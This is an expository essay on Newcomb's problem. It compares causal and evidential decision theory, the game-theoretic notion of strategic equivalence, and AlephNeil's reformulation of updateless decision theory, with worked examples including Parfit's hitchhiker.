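# Strategic equivalence of decision problems and the use of causal reasoning in Newcomb's problem

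## Newcomb's problem and the causal and evidential rules of choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome of a choice is uncertain. A chooser can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent one. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a very good record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the closed box if it forecast that the chooser would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise. The chooser knows all of this except the forecast, and wants as much money as possible.

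| | Predictor foresaw one box (closed box full) | Predictor foresaw two boxes (closed box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Each choice in Newcomb's problem seems to have a decisive reason in its favor. Nearly everyone who takes only the closed box leaves with $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000. But the chooser can't change whether the million is already in the closed box, and taking the transparent box as well adds $1,000 either way.

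The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and made it famous with his 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Neal (2026) observes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of argument have produced no consensus.

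Neal lists conditions that fill in details the short story leaves open, some of which affect the arithmetic. The predictor belongs to the physical world and cannot see the future. It fills the boxes before the chooser starts to deliberate, and the chooser then has ample time. If the deliberation came first, it could influence the prediction, and the conflict would disappear. The chooser plays once and values money in proportion to its amount. The predictor's accuracy, R, is a conditional probability. Among people who take one box, the predictor foresaw that choice with probability R, and the same is true among people who take two. Nothing else the chooser knows, such as a first inclination towards one box, changes this probability once the act is given.

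The predictor's accuracy is stated conditional on each choice because a high overall success rate is not enough to make a Newcomb problem. Suppose 99% of people take one box and a predictor forecasts one box for everybody. This predictor is right 99% of the time, but it has no skill at telling one-boxers from two-boxers, and the closed box is full for both.

### The two rules in numbers

Both main rules tell the chooser to maximize expected utility, the average of an act's possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, but they use different probabilities as weights. Let K stand for a state of the world that the act cannot influence (here, the closed box being full or empty), and let m(A, K) be the money that act A yields in state K. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow writes the two formulas so that they differ in a single term.

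Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the expected outcome given that the chooser performs them. Each state gets its probability conditional on the act:

V(A) = Σ Pr(K | A) × m(A, K)

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the outcomes they would cause, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Each state gets its plain probability, the same for every act:

U(A) = Σ Pr(K) × m(A, K)

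In both cases the sum runs over all the states K. Now take a predictor who is 99% accurate. Under EDT the closed box is full with probability 0.99 if the chooser takes one box, and with probability 0.01 if the chooser takes two:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT favours one box by a factor of ninety. Under CDT there is one probability that the box is full, call it q, and it goes into both lines:

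U(one box) = q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $0 = $1,000,000q

U(two boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = $1,000,000q + $1,000

Two boxes come out $1,000 ahead whatever q is, so a follower of CDT need not even estimate it.

Gallow grants that q is not fixed, since a chooser who leans towards two boxes ought to suspect that the predictor foresaw this, but shows that CDT's ranking stays the same. Let b be the chooser's own probability of taking both boxes. With the 99% predictor, q = 0.01b + 0.99(1 − b), which is 0.99 − 0.98b. Under CDT, one box is then worth $990,000 − $980,000b, and two boxes $991,000 − $980,000b. Both values fall as b rises, but two boxes are always worth $1,000 more. CDT compares the two values at the same b. EDT in effect compares the value of one box at b = 0 with the value of two boxes at b = 1, which again gives $990,000 and $11,000.

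How good must the predictor be before EDT and CDT disagree? Put R in place of 0.99. One box is worth R × $1,000,000 under EDT. Two boxes are worth (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − R × $1,000,000. One box wins when

R × $2,000,000 > $1,001,000, that is, when R > 0.5005.

EDT recommends leaving the small prize whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, so the conflict between the rules does not depend on near-miraculous foresight. In general, the threshold exceeds one half by the small prize divided by twice the large one. Gallow uses this to construct a more realistic version of the problem, in which television producers run contestants' social media accounts through software that predicts their choice with 51% reliability, and the sure prize is $10,000. The threshold there is 50.5%, so EDT still recommends leaving the $10,000, which has an expected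 value of $510,000, compared with $500,000 for taking it.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who had just come across Nozick's article, proposed a version of the causal formula in May 1972, in a letter to David Lewis later published as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*. His weights were the probabilities of conditionals of the form "if I were to do A, S would come about". He allowed that taking one box may be evidence that the million is there, but wrote that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for doing it. He also accepted the awkward consequence that someone who has taken both boxes should bet on not getting the million. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978, and Brian Skyrms and Lewis then gave versions that drop the conditionals and put the causal facts into the states K instead. These versions agree about Newcomb's problem, according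 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, so the formula with Pr(K) can stand for all of them here.

### Dominance and what it presupposes

The case for taking both boxes can also be made without probabilities. One act dominates another if it yields more in every state. In each column of the table, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, so it is the dominant act. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines a friend who helped to fill the boxes, knows what is in the closed one, and has agreed to signal which choice would pay better. The friend will signal "both" whether the closed box is empty or full, so the chooser knows the advice without seeing the signal.

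Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong, though, when the choice affects which outcome occurs. Studying makes a student more likely to pass an exam, but dominance reasoning ignores this and favors not studying, because she would be better off with an evening of fun whether she passes or fails. In the textbook's numbers, passing is worth 1 if she studies and 5 if she has fun instead, while failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she has fun. She has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should study according to both CDT and EDT, because here the conditional probabilities reflect the causal effect of studying.

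The dominance argument therefore requires states that are independent of the acts, either probabilistically or causally. States are probabilistically independent of the acts if learning which act the chooser performs does not change the probability of any state. They are causally independent if the act has no influence on which state obtains. The exam states are neither. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the closed box are causally but not probabilistically independent of the choice, so a follower of CDT will use the dominance argument and a follower of EDT will reject it.

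A causal graph makes the distinction exact. It has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. The joint probability of all the variables is then the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. In the graph that *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives for Newcomb's problem, the chooser's predisposition determines the act, and the act and the closed box's contents together determine the outcome. The predictor's forecast also depends on the predisposition, so the box's contents and the act are correlated although no arrow connects them.

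An intervention sets a variable from outside. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) defines this mathematically as deleting the variable's own factor and fixing its value wherever it occurs in the other factors, which are otherwise unchanged. Suppose half of all choosers are disposed to take one box, everybody acts on their disposition, and the predictor reads it correctly 99 times in 100. An onlooker who sees someone take one box infers their disposition and gives a full box a probability of 0.99. An intervention that makes the chooser take one box removes the arrow from disposition to act. The act is then no longer evidence about the disposition, so the probability of a full box stays at its starting value, 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. Intervening to make the chooser take both boxes also gives 0.5. The causal values are therefore $500,000 for taking one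 box and $501,000 for taking both.

Statisticians call this pattern confounding, and Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the two rules in their notation. EDT maximizes the expected utility among those who in fact perform the act, while CDT maximizes the expected utility if an intervention set the act. In his running example, which has no predictor, a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, and in the usual version smoking itself is harmless. Someone who enjoys smoking and accepts this account is better off smoking whether or not they have the lesion, but smoking is evidence that they have it. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, concluded that much of the dispute between the two camps is misplaced because it depends on whether one conditions on an event or on an action to bring that event about. This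 distinction identifies precisely where the camps disagree, but they still dispute which calculation should govern the choice.

### Trees, information sets and strategies

Graphs show what causes what. One needs a decision tree to compare whole plans of action and to say when two problems have the same payoffs. The tree shows who moves when and what they know at the time. An ordinary example is enough to introduce its parts.

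At five in the morning, in a garage without windows, a street vendor loads her cart with either umbrellas or ice cream. By then the day's weather has set in, with a 0.4 probability of rain and a 0.6 probability of dry weather. On a wet day umbrellas earn $200 and ice cream $10; on a dry day umbrellas earn $20 and ice cream $100.

The tree begins at a chance node, where the branch taken is random and the vendor's plans cannot alter the probabilities. One branch leads to rain and the other to dry weather. The vendor moves at the end of each branch, and the tree then ends in a payoff. Because she cannot see outside, she cannot tell her two decision points apart. They form one information set, which is a group of points that the chooser cannot distinguish, so the same plan applies at all of them.

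A strategy, or policy, is a complete plan that specifies what to do in every situation the chooser could face. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) formally defines a pure strategy for one-person trees as a plan that assigns one action to each information set, including sets that the chooser will never reach if she follows the plan. A behavioural strategy assigns a probability to each action available at each information set. In the garage, the vendor has two pure strategies. Loading umbrellas earns 0.4 × $200 + 0.6 × $20 = $92 on average, and loading ice cream earns 0.4 × $10 + 0.6 × $100 = $64. If she loads umbrellas with probability p, her expected earnings are $64 + $28p, which is highest when p = 1. These averages are unconditional expected utilities because they use the probabilities that hold before anyone has observed anything.

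CDT and EDT agree about her choice. Loading umbrellas does not cause rain, and because she loads them without knowing whether it will rain, it is not evidence of rain either. The probability of rain given umbrellas is therefore the same as the unconditional probability, 0.4, and both formulas give $92 and $64.

If the garage has a window, the single information set splits into two. She now has four pure strategies, because she can pair either load with either kind of weather. The best is umbrellas when it rains and ice cream when it is dry, which yields 0.4 × $200 + 0.6 × $100 = $140. She reaches the same answer whether she compares the four plans in advance or looks out of the window and chooses the load that pays best in the weather she sees. The two methods agree in any finite tree that contains only chance nodes and decision points, provided the chooser forgets nothing along the way.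 Piccione and Rubinstein studied what happens when the chooser can forget. Their definition even allows two points on the same path through the tree to share an information set, so that someone who reaches the second cannot tell whether they have already passed the first.

Newcomb's problem fits this scheme except at its first node. The chooser cannot see whether the closed box is full or empty, so the two decision points form one information set, like the vendor's in the windowless garage. But the first node is not a chance node, because its probabilities change with the chooser's strategy. The closed box is 99% likely to be full if the strategy is "one box" and 1% likely if it is "two boxes". *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer AlephNeil on the web forum LessWrong, treats such points as a third kind of node, where the branch depends on the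 chooser's strategy whether or not the chooser has carried it out yet. These can be called "prediction nodes". Judged as strategies from the start of the tree, "one box" has an expected payoff of $990,000 and "two boxes" has one of $11,000. EDT gives the same numbers, and a follower of CDT who accepts them all will still take both boxes once the boxes are in place.

AlephNeil then argues that the prediction node is interchangeable with an ordinary decision point belonging to the chooser, in the same information set as the real choice. This depends on certain views about personal identity, on which a person does not differ in principle from a functionally identical automaton. The new tree has no predictor, only one person who moves twice without knowing which move is which. The earlier move causes the box to be full or empty, so causal reasoning can take that effect into account. If every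 strategy has the same payoff in both problems, may the chooser solve the easier one and apply the answer to the original?

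## When two decision problems are strategically equivalent

Before carrying an answer from one problem to another, a chooser needs to know exactly what the two have in common. Strategic equivalence requires only that their strategies have matching payoffs. Describe a decision problem by the set S of strategies open to the chooser and a function u that gives each strategy s its expected payoff u(s), calculated from the start of the tree. Let a second problem have strategies S′ and payoff function u′. The two problems are strategically equivalent if some one-to-one pairing f matches the strategies in S with those in S′, with none left over on either side, such that

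u′(f(s)) = u(s) for every strategy s in S.

The street vendor in the windowless garage has two pure strategies, worth $92 (umbrellas) and $64 (ice cream). Her problem is strategically equivalent to choosing between an envelope holding $92 and one holding $64. The $92 envelope is paired with umbrellas, so if she would take that envelope, she should load umbrellas. With a window she has four strategies, worth $140, $92, $64 and $16, so the equivalent problem has four envelopes. In general, two one-person problems with finitely many strategies are equivalent exactly when they have the same list of payoffs, sorted by size and including repeats. If two strategies tie, more than one pairing works.

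The set S has to be specified carefully because the same tree can yield different problems depending on which strategies are allowed. cousin_it (2014), in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, represented problems with predictors as one-person trees, and a commenter, Scott Garrabrant, pointed out a gap. Suppose someone copies you and puts both copies in identical situations, where you win only if the two choose differently. With a mixed strategy, you pick a complete plan at random and follow it everywhere, so the copies always make the same choice and you lose. With a behavioural strategy, you randomize afresh at each decision point. If you choose the first option with probability p each time, you win with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one half at p = 1/2. cousin_it settled on behavioural strategies.

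One-to-one pairing can also fail for trivial reasons. Suppose the vendor may stay at home and earn nothing. If she first decides whether to go out and then what to load, she has four pure strategies, worth $92, $64, $0 and $0, because a complete plan specifies what she would load even if she plans to stay at home. If she instead makes a single choice between staying at home and going out with one of the two loads, she has three, worth $92, $64 and $0. Four strategies cannot be paired one-to-one with three, even though the two problems don't differ in any way that matters.

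A looser version of the relation therefore merges duplicate strategies before looking for a pairing. In *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger define two strategies as duplicates if they give every player the same payoffs whatever the opponents do. In a one-person problem with chance already averaged out, this merges any two strategies with equal expected payoffs. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger warn that such ties have two sources. The vendor's two stay-at-home plans tie because they lead to the same events. An errand that paid exactly $64 would tie with ice cream only by coincidence, but the merged list would treat both ties alike. If the chooser took the answer "$64" back to the original problem, she would still have to decide between ice cream and the errand, which lead to different events.

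### From trees to tables, and Thompson's transformations

Game theorists have studied this kind of equivalence since the early 1950s, mostly for games with several players. They call the tree, with its order of moves and its information sets, the extensive form of a game. The normal form is a table of the payoffs for each combination of the players' strategies, and the reduced normal form is the same table with duplicate strategies merged. With one player, the table just lists each strategy with its payoff, which is the pair S and u again.

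Experimenters move from tree to table when they use the "strategy method". Subjects state a complete plan for a sequential game instead of playing it move by move, which reveals what they would do at points that play might never reach. Battigalli (2024) notes in *Cognitive Hierarchies and the Strategy Method* that the method's theoretical validity depends on which theory of choice and strategic reasoning one adopts.

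*Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form* (Thompson, 1952) identifies four changes to a tree that preserve its reduced table and suffice to turn any game into any equivalent one. It builds on a simplification from *A simplification of games in extensive form* (Quine, Krentel and McKinsey, 1951). Small trees illustrate how much each change discards.

Interchanging moves swaps the order of two moves when whoever moves later doesn't know the earlier move. In the windowless garage, the weather sets in before the vendor loads her cart. If we redraw the tree so that she loads first and the weather arrives afterwards with the same probabilities, her strategies still earn $92 and $64. She still doesn't know the weather when she loads, but the tree no longer preserves the original order of events. In a two-player game, that order may matter to the players. Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019),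 in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*, remark that only the first mover can fear or hope that someone is spying.

Coalescing of moves combines successive decisions into one. For example, if a vendor first decides whether to go out and then whether to load umbrellas or ice cream, the transformation gives her a single choice among staying home, taking umbrellas and taking ice cream. She can still bring about the same outcomes, but she now decides only once, so she loses the moment in the garage when she might have reconsidered.

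Thompson also allowed the addition of a superfluous move. Suppose the vendor shares her takings with her brother. If he sees the cart leave, he chooses where it will trade, and they earn $90 at the market or $60 at the station. If she stays at home they earn nothing and he has nothing to decide. Now change the arrangement so that he names a place every morning without knowing whether the cart is going out. On days when she stays at home, his choice makes no difference. Each of them still has two strategies, and the table is the same:

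| | Brother names the market | Brother names the station |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor stays at home | $0 | $0 |
| Vendor goes out | $90 | $60 |

But adding an idle move has changed what he knows when he chooses. In the original tree he knew that she had gone out, and in the new one he doesn't.

The remaining transformation, inflation–deflation, concerns what players know about their own past moves. Suppose the vendor herself chooses between the market and the station, and then sets a high or low price. The market brings $90 at the high price and $70 at the low price, and the station brings $40 and $60 respectively. If she knows where she is when she sets the price, a complete plan names the place she will go and a price for each place, so there are eight plans. Merging those that differ only in the price at the place she avoids leaves four, worth $90, $70, $40 and $60. Now suppose that fog and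 a poor memory keep her from knowing where she is, so that both pricing decisions are in one information set. She then has four plans with the same four payoffs. According to the argument for equivalence, losing the information makes no difference, because she can work out where she is from the plan she adopted.

The loss does appear if she chooses the place by tossing a coin. With her memory intact, she can set the price to suit the place, and she averages (90 + 60)/2 = $75. Without it, she averages $65 whichever price she sets.

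### How far the theorem reaches

Thompson's theorem says that two finite games have the same reduced normal form if and only if a finite series of these steps turns one into the other, apart from differences of labelling. The theorem applies only to games in which no path through the tree enters the same information set twice. AlephNeil's tree without a predictor does not meet this condition, because the chooser's two moves lie on one path and in one information set. Determining whether that tree is equivalent to Newcomb's problem therefore requires comparing payoffs directly.

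The original theorem did not cover chance moves either. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, extended it to them and argued that the transformations leave all the strategic features of a game unchanged. According to *Axiomatic Justification of Stable Equilibria*, one of their additions replaces a chance move at the end of a tree with its expected payoffs. For example, a branch that ends in a 0.4 chance of $200 and a 0.6 chance of $20 becomes a branch that ends in $92. The new branch carries no risk, but it is exactly as good as the old one for someone who values money in proportion to its amount, as the chooser in Newcomb's problem does. Kohlberg and Mertens made invariance a condition on any acceptable solution of a game, but this leaves open whether reason requires it of a single chooser.

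Elmes and Reny (1994), in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, rejected inflation–deflation because, they argued, it changes a game's strategic features. It can turn a game in which players remember everything into one in which they forget. They showed that interchange, coalescing and a modified form of the superfluous move are enough to reduce any finite game without forgetting to its reduced normal form. Battigalli and colleagues welcomed this because they regard a player's memory as a personal trait, like a taste, and not part of the rules of the game.

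They also proposed a stricter relation, behavioural equivalence, under which each combination of plans must produce the same complete path in both trees, not just the same payoffs. For finite trees without chance moves or forgetting, they proved that interchange (including moves made truly simultaneous) and coalescing generate exactly this relation. The superfluous move transformation doesn't preserve it, since the vendor and her brother have three possible paths when he sees the cart leave and four when he doesn't.

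Even Elmes and Reny's restricted set of steps can change a tree considerably. Mailath, Samuelson and Swinkels (1993) observe in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games* that games with the same reduced normal form can differ in their information sets and in their subgames, the parts of a tree that are themselves games. Anyone who thinks these features matter to a rational player must deny that the reduced table contains everything relevant.

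### Other kinds of sameness

"Strategic equivalence" has another meaning in game theory, which concerns best replies, the strategies that do best against given play by the opponents. Tewolde and Conitzer ask when two games in normal form must be strategically equivalent in this sense. One familiar case is a positive affine transformation, which multiplies a player's payoffs by a positive number and adds a constant. If we double the vendor's earnings and add $5, her strategies are worth $189 and $133 instead of $92 and $64. Umbrellas are still best, but no pairing of strategies between the two problems preserves the payoffs.

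The two meanings can give opposite results in Newcomb's problem. If we treat the contents of the closed box as an opponent's move, a best reply depends only on comparisons within a column of the payoff table, so subtracting $1,000,000 from both entries in the "full" column doesn't change it. Taking one box then pays $0 in either column and taking two pays $1,000, so taking two boxes is still the best reply. With a 99% accurate predictor, however, the subtraction changes the expected payoffs of taking one box and taking two from $990,000 and $11,000 to $0 and $1,000, which reverses their ranking.

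*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) defines three other kinds of equivalence between decision problems. Two problems are physically equivalent if they have the same states and acts, and the acts have the same consequences with the same utilities. They are experientially equivalent if the choosers observe the same things before deciding, and epistemically equivalent if the choosers assign the same probability to every proposition.

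Skalse points out that the last of these can fail even when two people stand before identical boxes. If one follows EDT and the other CDT, and each knows which theory they follow, each can predict their own choice and infer from it what the closed box contains. They therefore hold different beliefs. If two problems are the same only when the people facing them have the same beliefs, these two people face different problems, and comparing their winnings does not show which theory is better.

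Strategically equivalent problems can differ in their physical workings, in what the chooser sees and in what she believes, as the vendor's garage and the two envelopes do. Problems can also look the same to the chooser without being strategically equivalent. If someone who fills the closed box on the toss of a coin replaces the 99% predictor, and the chooser is told nothing about how either of them works, she sees the same two boxes, and taking the transparent one still causes a gain of $1,000 and nothing else. But taking only the closed box is now worth $500,000 on average and taking both is worth $501,000, so the problem is not strategically equivalent to the original.

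### Three problems with the same payoffs

In the ordinary Newcomb problem with a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. In a second problem, a host watches the chooser decide and only then prepares the closed box, putting in the million after seeing a choice of one box and nothing after seeing a choice of two. The host misreads the choice once in a hundred times, so the odds and the two payoffs are the same as with the predictor. In a third problem, someone with $11,000 can keep it or spend it on a bond worth $990,000. There are again two strategies with the same two payoffs, so all three problems are strategically equivalent.

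| | Chance of the million after the better strategy | After the worse strategy | Does the choice influence whether the million is there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Newcomb | 99% | 1% | No |
| Box filled after the choice | 99% | 1% | Yes |
| Purchase | No million on offer | No million on offer | Does not arise |

One-boxing is equally strong evidence of a full box whether the host fills the box before or after the choice, so EDT treats the two versions alike. CDT treats them differently because the host's action is an effect of the choice when the box is filled afterward. It recommends taking one box in that version and two boxes in the ordinary problem. Nobody disagrees about the purchase.

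One of Kohlberg and Mertens's steps turns the late-filling version into the purchase by replacing the host's occasional mistake, a chance move at the end of the tree, with expected payoffs. This leaves a choice between $990,000 and $11,000. None of their steps turns the ordinary problem into the late-filling version. Interchange reverses the order of moves, but it requires that the later mover know nothing of the earlier move, and the late host has seen the choice. If the forecast were an ordinary chance move with a fixed probability q of a full box, interchange would put the filling after the choice and leave q the same for both options, so taking two boxes would be worth $1,000 more than taking one.

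The ordinary problem thus matches the other two only through its payoff function. Giving it the payoffs $990,000 and $11,000 already treats the prediction as varying with the strategy, which a critic may say begs the question.

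## Turning the predictor's move into the chooser's own

Someone who would buy the $990,000 bond may still take both boxes, because the two problems share only their payoffs. AlephNeil's May 2010 essay *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* proposes an equivalent problem much closer to the original. It keeps the boxes, the prizes and the order of events, and changes only who makes the first move. The essay explains updateless decision theory (UDT), which says to follow the strategy with the highest unconditional expected utility.

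AlephNeil's trees contain "Player" nodes (decision points), "Nature" nodes (chance events), and prediction nodes, which belong to "telepathic robots" that can see inside the player's mind. Such a robot has no goals and follows a fixed rule. Writers on LessWrong usually call it Omega.

Prediction nodes cause trouble for the ordinary recipe, which AlephNeil calls "naive decision theory": update your probabilities on what you observe, then take the act with the highest expected utility. The recipe takes for granted that the chooser knows how likely her evidence is in each state. At a prediction node that likelihood depends on a strategy she has yet to choose, and she would have to side with CDT or EDT "dogmatically" before the recipe gave her an answer. AlephNeil's way round this amounts to a procedure with five steps:

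1. Draw the tree of the original problem, with its payoffs and information sets.
2. Mark each prediction node, and note which of the chooser's information sets the forecast is about.
3. Replace each prediction node with a decision point that belongs to the chooser and lies in that same information set. If the predictor sometimes errs, add a chance node straight after it.
4. Solve the new problem, which contains only decision points and chance nodes.
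5. Follow the same strategy in the original problem.

The third step requires relabelling the predictor's actions. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) formally defines an information set so that every point in it must offer the same actions. But the predictor fills the closed box or leaves it empty, while the chooser takes one box or two. The new decision point therefore has to offer "one box" and "two boxes". Under the rules of the transformed problem, choosing "one box" at that point fills the closed box, and choosing "two boxes" leaves it empty.

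AlephNeil calls the games before and after the replacement "isomorphic (for the purposes of decision theory)", meaning that they share all the structure that matters to a choice. One reader urged AlephNeil to publish in a philosophy or game theory journal, since a reformulation that makes taking one box the "rational" strategy might be a fairly big deal. AlephNeil replied that the theory was the work of Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov, two other contributors to the forum.

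### Newcomb's problem in two moves

In the two-move version with a 99% accurate predictor, the chooser first moves in the predictor's place and picks "one box" or "two boxes". A chance node leaves that move alone with probability 0.99 and reverses it with probability 0.01. The closed box then receives the million if the result is "one box" and stays empty if it is "two boxes". Finally, the chooser moves again, and this time she keeps whatever she takes. Both moves look the same to her, and at the second she can't remember whether she has already made the first.

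The chooser's information set now contains three points: the move in the predictor's place, the real move with a full box, and the real move with an empty one. A pure strategy prescribes the same choice at all three, so only four courses of events are possible.

| Strategy | Chance node | Probability | Closed box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Keeps the first move | 0.99 | Full | $1,000,000 |
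| One box | Reverses it | 0.01 | Empty | $0 |
| Two boxes | Keeps the first move | 0.99 | Empty | $1,000 |
| Two boxes | Reverses it | 0.01 | Full | $1,001,000 |

"One box" averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and "two boxes" averages 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Each strategy has the same average payoff as the strategy of the same name in the original problem, so the two problems are strategically equivalent. But her first move now causes the box to be full or empty, whereas in the original problem her choice was only correlated with its contents.

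The new tree also has branches that neither strategy reaches. If the chooser could pick "one box" at the first move and "two boxes" at the second, she would average $991,000, which is $1,000 better than taking one box throughout. This is the gain that two-boxers see in the original problem. Here she can't plan for it, because she would need to act differently at points she can't tell apart. (A chooser who flips a coin might manage it by luck, and the equivalence then holds only if the predictor forecasts by a separate flip with the same odds, as *How to formalize predictors* recommends.)

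### What the replacement assumes

Checking the arithmetic doesn't require a view on personal identity, but AlephNeil needs philosophy for the stronger claim that the two games are the same for the purposes of decision theory, so that a good reason for an act in one is a good reason for it in the other. AlephNeil lists four views from which UDT arises and holds that anyone who takes them seriously must accept this conclusion. The essay doesn't specify which view supports which part of the argument, though this is not hard to work out.

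One is that there is no "objective present moment". A two-boxer insists that the prediction is over while the choice is happening now. If "now" marks only a point of view, as "here" does, the chooser has no reason to leave the prediction out of the deliberation just because it came earlier.

The next claim is that there is no "persisting subjective identity". On this view, the person at the boxes and the person who woke up that morning resemble and affect each other, but no deeper fact makes them the same self. So there is also no deep fact that makes the person at the boxes the real chooser and the process inside the predictor someone else.

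In Newcomb's problem, treating the predictor's move as the chooser's own depends mostly on the view that a person does not differ in principle from a functionally identical automaton. If the predictor runs a perfect simulation of the chooser, the simulation is such an automaton, so its output is as much her decision as the one she makes in front of the boxes.

The last premise is that when a random event happens, all its outcomes occur, in "parallel universes", and our impression of a single definite result is another illusion of perspective. Newcomb's problem does not require this premise. It matters in problems where the forecast and the real choice lie on different branches of a coin toss, because without it the chooser would be acting for the sake of something that never happened.

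Even a reader who grants all four may doubt that they apply as widely as AlephNeil wants. A predictor that scored a questionnaire and was right 99% of the time would leave the payoffs unchanged, but nothing inside it would be functionally identical to the chooser. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* therefore uses an isomorphism between processes, whereas AlephNeil's is between games. Two processes are isomorphic if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one yields the other. An ordinary calculator is isomorphic to a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly where the first shows none, and a chooser is isomorphic to a faithful simulation of her. A predictor that looks for a gene correlated with two-boxing is not isomorphic to the chooser, and the post recommends taking both boxes against it even when the correlation is 99.9%. AlephNeil makes a similar distinction by representing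 a smoking lesion with a chance node. Both exceptions depend on how the prediction is made, which can't be determined from the payoffs alone.

### Choosing once, in advance

The chooser can also influence the predictor's move without making it herself. In the advance-choice version, she picks a binding strategy at the start. The predictor then reads it, with the same 1% error rate, and fills the closed box or leaves it empty. Later she carries out the strategy.

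The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one box before the prediction should do so. He uses "commitment" to mean what Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) called "binding", in which the person turns her future self into an automaton that executes the plan. She then has no decision left to make when the boxes arrive.

CDT gives this answer too. In the two states K, the predictor will now either read the strategy correctly (probability 0.99) or misread it (probability 0.01). The choice does not influence which state holds, so the causal values are the same averages as in the two-move version, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two.

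A follower of CDT can't use these states in the original problem, because the forecast is already fixed and the choice helps determine whether it is right.

The difference depends on more than timing. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes a chooser who locks in her decision before the predictor runs its calculation. If the predictor never looks at the decision and runs the same algorithm it would have run earlier, the forecast is still not an effect of the choice, and a follower of CDT still takes both boxes. The advance-choice version therefore works only if locking in the decision changes what the predictor reads.

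Fourny (2014) compares the two camps to two models of competition between firms. In Cournot's model, each firm sets its output while taking the other's as given. In Stackelberg's, one firm, the leader, moves first and the other, the follower, responds. Two-boxers treat the predictor as a Cournot rival whose action would have been the same whatever they did, and one-boxers treat it as a Stackelberg follower. On Fourny's reading, the problem is deliberately underspecified about how the predictor's past action and the chooser's present one depend on each other. The advance-choice version settles this by making the chooser the leader. A two-boxer can solve that version without objection and still deny that the chooser is the leader in the original problem.

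The two transformed problems are strategically equivalent to each other and to Newcomb's problem, but they change it in different ways. In the original, the chooser knows that the prediction is over and that her own choice is the real one. In the two-move version, she does not know which move she is making. In the advance-choice version, she knows her place in the sequence, but she decides before the prediction is made. In both versions, she can no longer be certain that the box is beyond her influence.

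### Parfit's hitchhiker

Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the chooser in Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, sees the result of the forecast before she acts. A thoroughly selfish traveller is stranded in the desert and will die without help. She has no money with her, but could pay once she reached a bank in town. A driver who is excellent at predicting behaviour comes by, and takes her to town only if the forecast is that she will pay.

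In the comments under the essay, AlephNeil assigns a utility of 0 to staying in the desert, 10 to a free rescue and 9 to a rescue followed by payment. The tree starts with a prediction node. One branch ends in the desert, and the other leads to the traveller's only decision, in town. If she reaches it, she knows she is safe, and refusing to pay gives her 10 instead of 9. But from the start of the tree, the strategy of paying is worth 9 and the strategy of refusing is worth 0, because a traveller who would refuse never leaves the desert.

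The two-move version replaces the driver's forecast with a move of the traveller's own, "pay" or "refuse". If she picks "refuse", the game ends in the desert. If she picks "pay", the car takes her to town, where she faces the same two options again without knowing that she has arrived. The strategy "pay" yields 9 and "refuse" yields 0, as before. The outcome worth 10 requires "pay" at the first move and "refuse" at the second, which no pure strategy can produce. The two decision points lie on one path, much as in the absent-minded driver, a puzzle about a motorist who can't tell two exits apart. AlephNeil regards that puzzle as a probabilistic variant of this one. In the advance-choice version, the traveller binds herself while in the desert, and the driver reads the result. Her binding choice causes the rescue, so under CDT, paying is better by 9 to 0.

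Paying can still be the better strategy when the driver is fallible. If the forecast is right 99% of the time, the strategy of paying has an expected value of 0.99 × 9 = 8.91, compared with 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 for refusing. In general, if R is the forecast's accuracy, paying is better at the outset when R × 9 > (1 − R) × 10, which means R is above about 52.6%.

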